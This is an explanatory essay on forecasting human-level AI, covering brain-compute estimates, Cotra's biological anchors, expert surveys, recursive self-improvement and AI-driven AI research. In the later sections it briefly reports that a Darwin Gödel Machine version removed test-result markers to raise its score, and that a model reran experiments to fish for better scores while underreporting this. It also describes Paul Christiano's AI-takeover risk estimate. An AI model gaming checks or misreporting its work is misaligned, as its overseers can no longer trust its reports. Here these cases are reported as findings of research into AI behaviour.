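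The visual cortex estimate requires guessing what share of the cortex works on tasks like classifying images. Carlsmith calls his guesses "very made-up". The limit method uses a physical law about the least energy needed to erase a bit of information, but it doesn't give a strict upper limit, because the brain may not work by operations that resemble a computer's.

All the methods are uncertain because researchers can't reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, and often don't know what task a group of neurons is performing. If each neuron were so complicated that it took a deep neural network to imitate, matching the brain might take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 below 10%.

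In 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17. So if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, computers as fast as a human brain already existed then. They lacked human intelligence because nobody had the program. Carlsmith warned that even if his best guesses were right, human-level AI might not come soon.

### Thirty years of learning

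In machine learning, engineers find the program by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished program. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture but took 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

People also have to learn. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so on the central estimate, a thirty-year-old's brain has done

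10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

With Carlsmith's whole range, the total is between 10^22 and 10^26.

The largest training runs have passed all of these figures. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes on the central estimate. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, guesses that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model on Epoch AI's list to exceed 10^26 FLOP, the top of the range.

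If a lifetime's worth of computing were enough, machines would have matched people several years ago. They haven't, although they can now do a large share of professional work. Perhaps the brain does more computing than Carlsmith thinks, or perhaps current training methods get less out of each operation than a child's brain does. The 10^24 total may also leave out too much, because a newborn's brain isn't a random network, and the total doesn't include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped it.

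### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built these doubts into a forecast of "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such an AI, so she used several biological quantities, or "anchors", as alternative estimates and gave each a weight. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, she also reserved a 10% probability for all of them being much too low.

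| Anchor | Training takes about as much computing as... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network needs if it learns within seconds or minutes how well it did | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network needs if it learns this after hours or weeks | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same network needs if it learns this after months or years | 15% |
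| Genome | a network needs if it has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10% |

The horizon matters because a system that has to run a company for a year to find out how well it did needs a year of computing for each lesson. The evolution anchor is the largest, at about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 human lifetimes of computing. Nearly all of that comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, because there are so many of them.

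Cotra then estimated how fast companies would close the gap. In a simplified version of the model, the number of years is

years = log(R/A) / log(g)

where R is the computing required, A is the amount available now, and g is the factor by which it grows each year. The growth factor includes better algorithms, since a method that needs half as many operations is as useful as twice as many chips. (Forecasters call the combined total "effective compute".)

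The anchors gave a very wide range of dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that the 2020 model implied about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a plain-language guide, gives about an 80% chance by 2100. The guide called the method the best available at the time, but less trustworthy than a model of how COVID-19 spreads.

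### How have the anchors fared?

The forecast now looks too slow, mostly because it underestimated progress in algorithms, an error unrelated to brains. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, draws on a comparison of the model with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

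That difference can change a forecast by a decade. Suppose training compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 to 10^35. This takes about 22 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. In the same comparison, putting the new growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model moved the date for human-level AI to 2030.

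Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a single paper about classifying images. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. In 2022 she moved her median estimate to an earlier date, 2040.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power has a limited effect on the predicted date. Carlsmith's estimates span a factor of 10,000, but when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it increases by that factor in less than four years. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's result.

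*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computing required was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It defends an objection by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that biological quantities are a poor guide to how much computing a machine needs, just as an aircraft designer in 1900 would have learned little from the number of calories a pigeon burns. Nobody can settle this yet, because full human-level AI doesn't exist and we don't know how much computing it takes. With corrected growth rates, Cotra's model could give roughly the right date and still be wrong about the computing required.

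The recent growth in computing can't continue for long either. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips give only 49% more performance per dollar each year, so most of the growth comes from spending, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a leading training run would grow from a billion dollars today to more than the world's annual output within ten years. So if machines haven't matched people by the mid-2030s, the remaining wait could be much longer than these trends suggest.

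### Predictions from 1950 to 2005

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, computers with 10^9 binary digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He was right about the hardware, since ordinary office computers had that much storage by 2000. GPT-4.5 met his standard in Jones and Bergen's 2025 study, about 25 years late and almost certainly with much more storage than he expected. Turing was more cautious about a test with no questions barred. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would take at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance of passing one.

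In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both men had watched programs go from nothing to proving theorems and solving algebra problems in about a decade, and they assumed the rest would be about as hard. But the programs worked on small, well-defined problems. Seeing, walking and understanding ordinary conversation turned out to be far harder for machines than logic.

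Simon and Minsky both believed that thinking is a kind of computation. That may well be true, but it didn't help them predict when machines would replicate human intelligence, because they couldn't tell from it how much of the program was still missing.

Moravec tried to do better by measuring. He scaled up his estimate for the retina to about 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. In the late 1990s he predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s, which was a good forecast of hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar approach in 2005 and predicted human-level AI by 2029. That date is now later than some of the forecasts below, though people long treated it as wildly optimistic. Carlsmith notes that both men knew hardware wasn't enough and gave separate arguments about software.

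### What have experts expected?

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest surveys of AI researchers, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, with 2,778 researchers, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

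Some researchers in the same survey estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. Their combined estimate was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but this date is 69 years later than the date for tasks. Researchers evidently don't have a settled view on the timing. People who build AI also aren't necessarily good at forecasting it.

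Forecasts of human-level AI seem to have erred in both directions. Simon and Minsky expected it much too early, while Cotra and the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 appear to have underestimated the pace of progress so far.

Predictions on forecasting platforms have moved the same way. Metaculus users forecast when an AI system will pass a set of tests that includes a two-hour imitation game and assembling a model car. In 2020 the typical forecast was around 2070, and by early 2025 it was about 2031.

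### Forecasts in 2026

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. In August 2026 it published a simple model of when AI will be able to replace a leading company's human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI had made programmers twice as fast. He thought that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could fully replace programmers once it made them about 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 (twice normal speed) to 19 (20 times normal speed). That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so full replacement would be possible in the spring of 2028.

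In November the group moved its dates forward. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Based largely on this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. (How far such feedback can go is a separate question.)

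These forecasters publish their models and correct them openly, which few others do. But their previous model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November 2026, and a model that gave it such low odds may be wrong in other ways too. METR's estimate is also rough. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A stricter rule could cause a longer delay, so any forecast depends partly on guesses about politics.

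People who run or work for AI companies mostly expect human-level AI soon. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said it was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. These insiders know about unreleased systems. Their companies also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, though *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow progress down.

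Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, began a series of lectures in Toronto in November by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would be about as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He put the risk at about 10% for the coming year (Constantin, 2026) and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026).

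This forecast about risk combines the question of whether such powerful AI will exist with the question of whether people will lose control of it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano has also answered the first question separately. He sees a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. So he thinks such a system could well exist in a year without having taken over. Someone more optimistic about control could accept his view of the technology and reject most of the risk.

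Sceptics disagree with these forecasts for different reasons. Some expect powerful AI but think the shortest timelines are wrong. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. *Reevaluating AI 2027 Timelines, Takeoff, Alignment and China* argues that progress has been steady rather than accelerating. It cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Their length rose from 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a slower rise than before o3. But Claude Mythos then reached 186 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

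Among other sceptics, van Rooij and colleagues expect only "decoys" of human intelligence in the next few decades, and Landgrebe and Smith say machines will never replicate it.

### Which forecasts need the brain to compute?

Cotra's, Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts depend most directly on the brain, because they use it to estimate how much computing power a machine needs. Even these forecasts need only the claim that a computer with enough power, perhaps about 10^15 FLOP/s, could do what the brain does. They don't strictly require the computational theory of mind. Carlsmith says his estimates don't assume that the brain performs operations like a computer's.

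The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on programmers' speed, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, not on the brain. A discovery that the brain doesn't compute would change none of those numbers. Survey respondents and company leaders rarely explain their forecasts in enough detail to show whether they depend on a view of the brain.

An extrapolation assumes that the trend won't stop below human level, and the computational view has some bearing on that assumption. If human intelligence is an ordinary computation, a computer could in principle have any human ability, so a permanent ceiling is less likely. If Penrose were right that human thinking relies on an uncomputable process, the trends could continue for years and then level off before machines gained the abilities that require it. The computational view therefore affects how likely we should think it is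 that machines will ever match people, but it hardly affects how soon they will do it if they can.

Landgrebe and Smith's answer, "never," depends more on claims about the brain than any of the short forecasts do. They infer it from the kind of system they think the brain is, so evidence about brains could refute it. Evidence against a forecast for 2027 will mostly come from what machines can do that year.

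## Does the brain improve itself, and does it matter for machines?

Some of the forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that AI will soon speed up the research that produces better AI. The brain gets better at things without an engineer, but whether that makes it a precedent for this kind of feedback depends on what "improving itself" means. It can mean that a brain learns a skill, that it becomes better at learning, that people extend their abilities with tools and teaching, or that a system redesigns its own mechanism. There is good evidence that people do the first three, but not that they redesign their own brains.

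### Learning, and learning to learn

Learning changes the connections between neurons. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested this in mice learning to balance on a rotating rod. They marked the spines (tiny bumps on neurons where many synapses sit) that had recently grown, then used light to shrink them. The mice got worse at balancing. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different task didn't have this effect, so the skill seems to have depended on the particular connections that grew as the mice learned it.

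A brain can also get better at learning. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems. In each one, a monkey chose repeatedly between two objects, one of which always had food under it. Every problem used new objects, so the monkey's first choice could only be a guess. At first the monkeys needed several tries to learn which object to pick. After more than 250 problems, they were right on the second try about 97% of the time. They had learned to stay with the first object if it had food under it and otherwise switch.

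Jane Wang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed an explanation in 2018. They suggested that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, over many similar tasks, until the region's moment-to-moment activity works as a second, faster learning process. To show that this was possible, they trained an artificial network on many versions of Harlow's task and then froze its connections. The network still learned each new problem after one try, because its activity preserved what had happened on that try. The odd-or-even machine is a very simple case of this, since its table never changes but its state depends on its earlier inputs.

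The model also reproduced several older findings from animals and people, but this is weaker evidence than a new prediction. In 2023, Ryoma Hattori and colleagues ran a more direct test with mice that had to track which of two options was rewarded more often. Blocking changes to synapses in one part of the frontal cortex prevented the mice from improving over many sessions. In expert mice, the same treatment didn't stop them from adjusting their choices from trial to trial, but silencing the region made them worse at it. We would expect this if the brain builds the fast learner by changing connections between neurons, then runs it through neural activity. The test covered only one region and one kind of task.

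Brains improve their own learning, but as far as anyone knows, the slow process that makes this possible stays much the same throughout life.

### Tools, schools and other people

People also extend their abilities with external tools. Most adults can multiply two six-digit numbers with pencil and paper, but hardly any can do it in their heads.

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade during the 20th century. This rise, called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, was much too fast for genes to explain. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that Norwegian men's scores rose and later fell even when they compared brothers, which points to environmental causes. Possible causes include better schooling, better nutrition and more practice with abstract puzzles. The gains were larger on some kinds of test than on others, so they probably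 overstate how much more intelligent people became.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge accumulated over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make the group's most complicated equipment. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and did without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. The survivors had brains as good as their grandparents' and badly needed the equipment, but they couldn't reinvent it.

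### Can a brain reprogram itself?

Nobody can inspect their own synapses, strengthen a chosen one, or replace the rule by which dopamine changes them. Drugs and surgery can alter a brain, but only crudely. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), Brette argues that a brain's plasticity, its capacity to change its connections, isn't self-programming at all:

1. To program a system is to change it arbitrarily, in whatever way a goal requires.
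2. A brain's connections change only as particular biological processes allow.
3. So a brain that learns is not programming itself.

Brette gives the example of a cat, which can't program itself to play chess. Someone who could rewire the cat's brain might in theory turn it into a chess player, but that person would be the programmer. He also rejects the idea that evolution programs the brain, because evolution has no goal and the genome contains no map of the brain's connections.

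Step 2 is a problem for this argument because it is also true of machines. A program that rewrites itself does so by following rules. In 1950, Turing asked how a learning machine's rules could change if those rules determine everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States. So a better question is what range of changes a system can make, and whether it can direct them towards a goal.

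People can improve themselves more than cats can. Someone who wants to play chess can buy a book, choose exercises and practise. Brette accepts that an educated person can carry out a list of instructions, such as the steps of long multiplication. People can therefore give themselves new procedures, but only through practice, which is slow and gives them no direct control over their synapses. Brette is right that this falls far short of redesigning the brain.

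In *大脑是不是一台计算机？*, a Chinese review of Brette's latest book, Wang (2026) adds that machines are losing the features that Brette thinks distinguish them from brains, because nobody can fully explain how the most powerful AI systems reach their answers. Engineers can set any connection in an artificial network to any strength, but they usually don't know which strengths would produce a particular ability, so they have to train the network. Still, they can copy it thousands of times, change the training method and keep whichever version does best, which nobody can do with a brain.

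### Building the child instead of the adult

If learning produces most of what an adult can do, engineers may need to build only the learner. This was the idea behind Turing's child machine. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. He had tried to teach one such machine, but admitted his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

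The size of the human genome gives this idea some support. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. Storing just one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list an adult's connections one by one, and growth, chance and experience must fill in most of the detail.

The learner may still be hard to find. Evolution has already shaped much of a newborn's brain, and even a short program can be very hard to discover, as Turing's 1,000-unit program showed.

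Culture creates a different problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain. An emulated newborn would need an upbringing, and an emulated adult would know only what one person knows. The adult would be no better able to reinvent the kayak than the Polar Inuit were. To match what people achieve together, engineers would need many copies that specialize and learn from one another, or a way to give one machine a large part of human culture. Language models get much of that culture from text, which helps explain why they can answer questions on more subjects than any individual can. The text leaves out whatever people pass on by demonstration and never write down.

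### The intelligence explosion

If machines can be redesigned and brains can't, machine intelligence may not stop at the human level. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the classic argument for this in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

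Chalmers breaks the argument into steps. He writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. His step from human-level AI to AI+ assumes that people will build the human-level system by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Writing better programs or improving a learning method would probably qualify. Having children doesn't, because parents can't produce cleverer children just by getting better at reproduction. Brain emulation may not qualify either, because a more accurate copy of a person is no cleverer than the person, though it could run faster.

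Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the machines are nearly eleven times as intelligent as the first (1.1^25 ≈ 10.8). But if the gain halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, they never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers acknowledges that such diminishing returns could stop the process.

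François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that self-improving machines are unlikely to cause a runaway increase in intelligence. In his view, a brain is only one part of an intelligent system that also includes a body, a society and its tools, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping. He observed that very clever people rarely achieve much more than others, and that no individual has designed anything more intelligent than themselves. Civilization does improve itself, but he thought it does so at a fairly steady pace. Science, for example, has far more researchers and better tools than it had a century ago, yet he saw no matching acceleration in its progress.

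The history of the Polar Inuit supports Chollet's claim that surroundings matter, but it doesn't show that surroundings would hold machines back for long. AI systems can start from the culture people have built, and if one finds a better method, engineers can give it to every copy the same day. Together, the copies might act more like a society than an individual. They would still have to wait for experiments, chip factories and anything else that takes time in the outside world.

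### A growth model with one unknown

A simple equation makes the disagreement clearer. Let I be the intelligence of the system doing the research, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = I^k

The exponent k measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further gains. The solutions are (1 + t/2)² for k = 0.5, e^t for k = 1, and 1/(1 − t) for k = 2.

| Time t | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
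|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | No finite value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | |

When k is 0.5, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. When k is 1, every doubling takes equally long, so growth is exponential. When k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, then an eighth. These times add up to 1, so intelligence grows without limit as t approaches 1. No real system could grow without limit, because it would run out of chips, energy or things to discover, but it could change enormously before it ran out.

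The value of k is what people disagree about. Good's explosion needs k to be at least 1, and Chollet's steady progress would put it near 0. Two effects pull in opposite directions: more intelligent researchers solve harder problems, but the easiest discoveries come first, so the remaining problems keep getting harder. We can't work out which effect is stronger from the claim that the brain is a computation. (Intelligence may also not be a single quantity, and k could change as it grows.)

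### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change will help it reach its goal. This would avoid harmful changes if its assumptions were correct, but Gödel's theorem implies that some useful changes would have no proof. Proofs about realistic programs are also very hard to find, and nobody has built a practical version.

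*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that no computable procedure can reliably certify that a system has general intelligence, even if the system runs the procedure on itself. It concludes that self-improvement schemes based on such certificates are ill-posed. But a system can improve without a certificate, as animals did during evolution.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025 by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaces proofs with tests. It starts with a program that uses a language model to write software. The program edits its own code, and the system keeps the versions that work and continues from them. After 80 rounds, its score on a set of real programming problems had risen from 20% to 50%. The system had improved its tools and working methods, but the language model itself never changed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues,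 2026) notes that parts of the search process also stayed fixed. Zhang's team also found that one version had raised its score without solving the problem, by removing the markers they used to detect invented test results.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve came closer to a full loop of self-improvement in 2025. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training the Gemini models, some of which power AlphaEvolve. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the feedback was real but very small.

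### Can AI do AI research?

AI companies want systems that can do their researchers' whole job, including choosing what to work on. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they couldn't look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6.

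The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the finished papers scored only 2 and 1, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticized the research itself, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew an AI had written them.

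In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported on an Epoch AI test with a more objective score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Sol's method seems to have been copied from older techniques, and it achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how slow it was. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned it only briefly in its report. Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper during training, still didn't fully match its result.

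These failures fit a broader pattern. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on those that require judgement. When the models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, and it's much harder to check automatically whether a research question was worth asking.

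AI can still speed up research that people direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code of the same quality would make researchers more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagree.

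METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before suggests a larger effect. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, uses that estimate to work out how much AI has sped up researchers. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so she infers that AI must have made methods improve about two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working 2² to 3², or about four to nine times, as fast. She raises this to about ten times because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

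This chain of estimates is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the estimate doesn't contradict the failed research projects, because people at Anthropic can choose the questions and leave the coding and experiments to AI, and the company also has unreleased models.

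If people have to keep supplying the judgement, their pace could limit the feedback. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeal to Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose AI does half the work a hundred times as fast, and people do the other half at their old pace. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original time, so it is only about twice as fast. Letting AI take over more of the people's half would speed the job up further, whereas making the AI even faster would hardly help.

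Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. One doubling of speed isn't enough to estimate k, partly because companies keep buying more chips. Once the number of staff and chips stops growing, progress should keep accelerating if k is above 1, but if k is well below 1, it should slow down even with AI doing most of the research.
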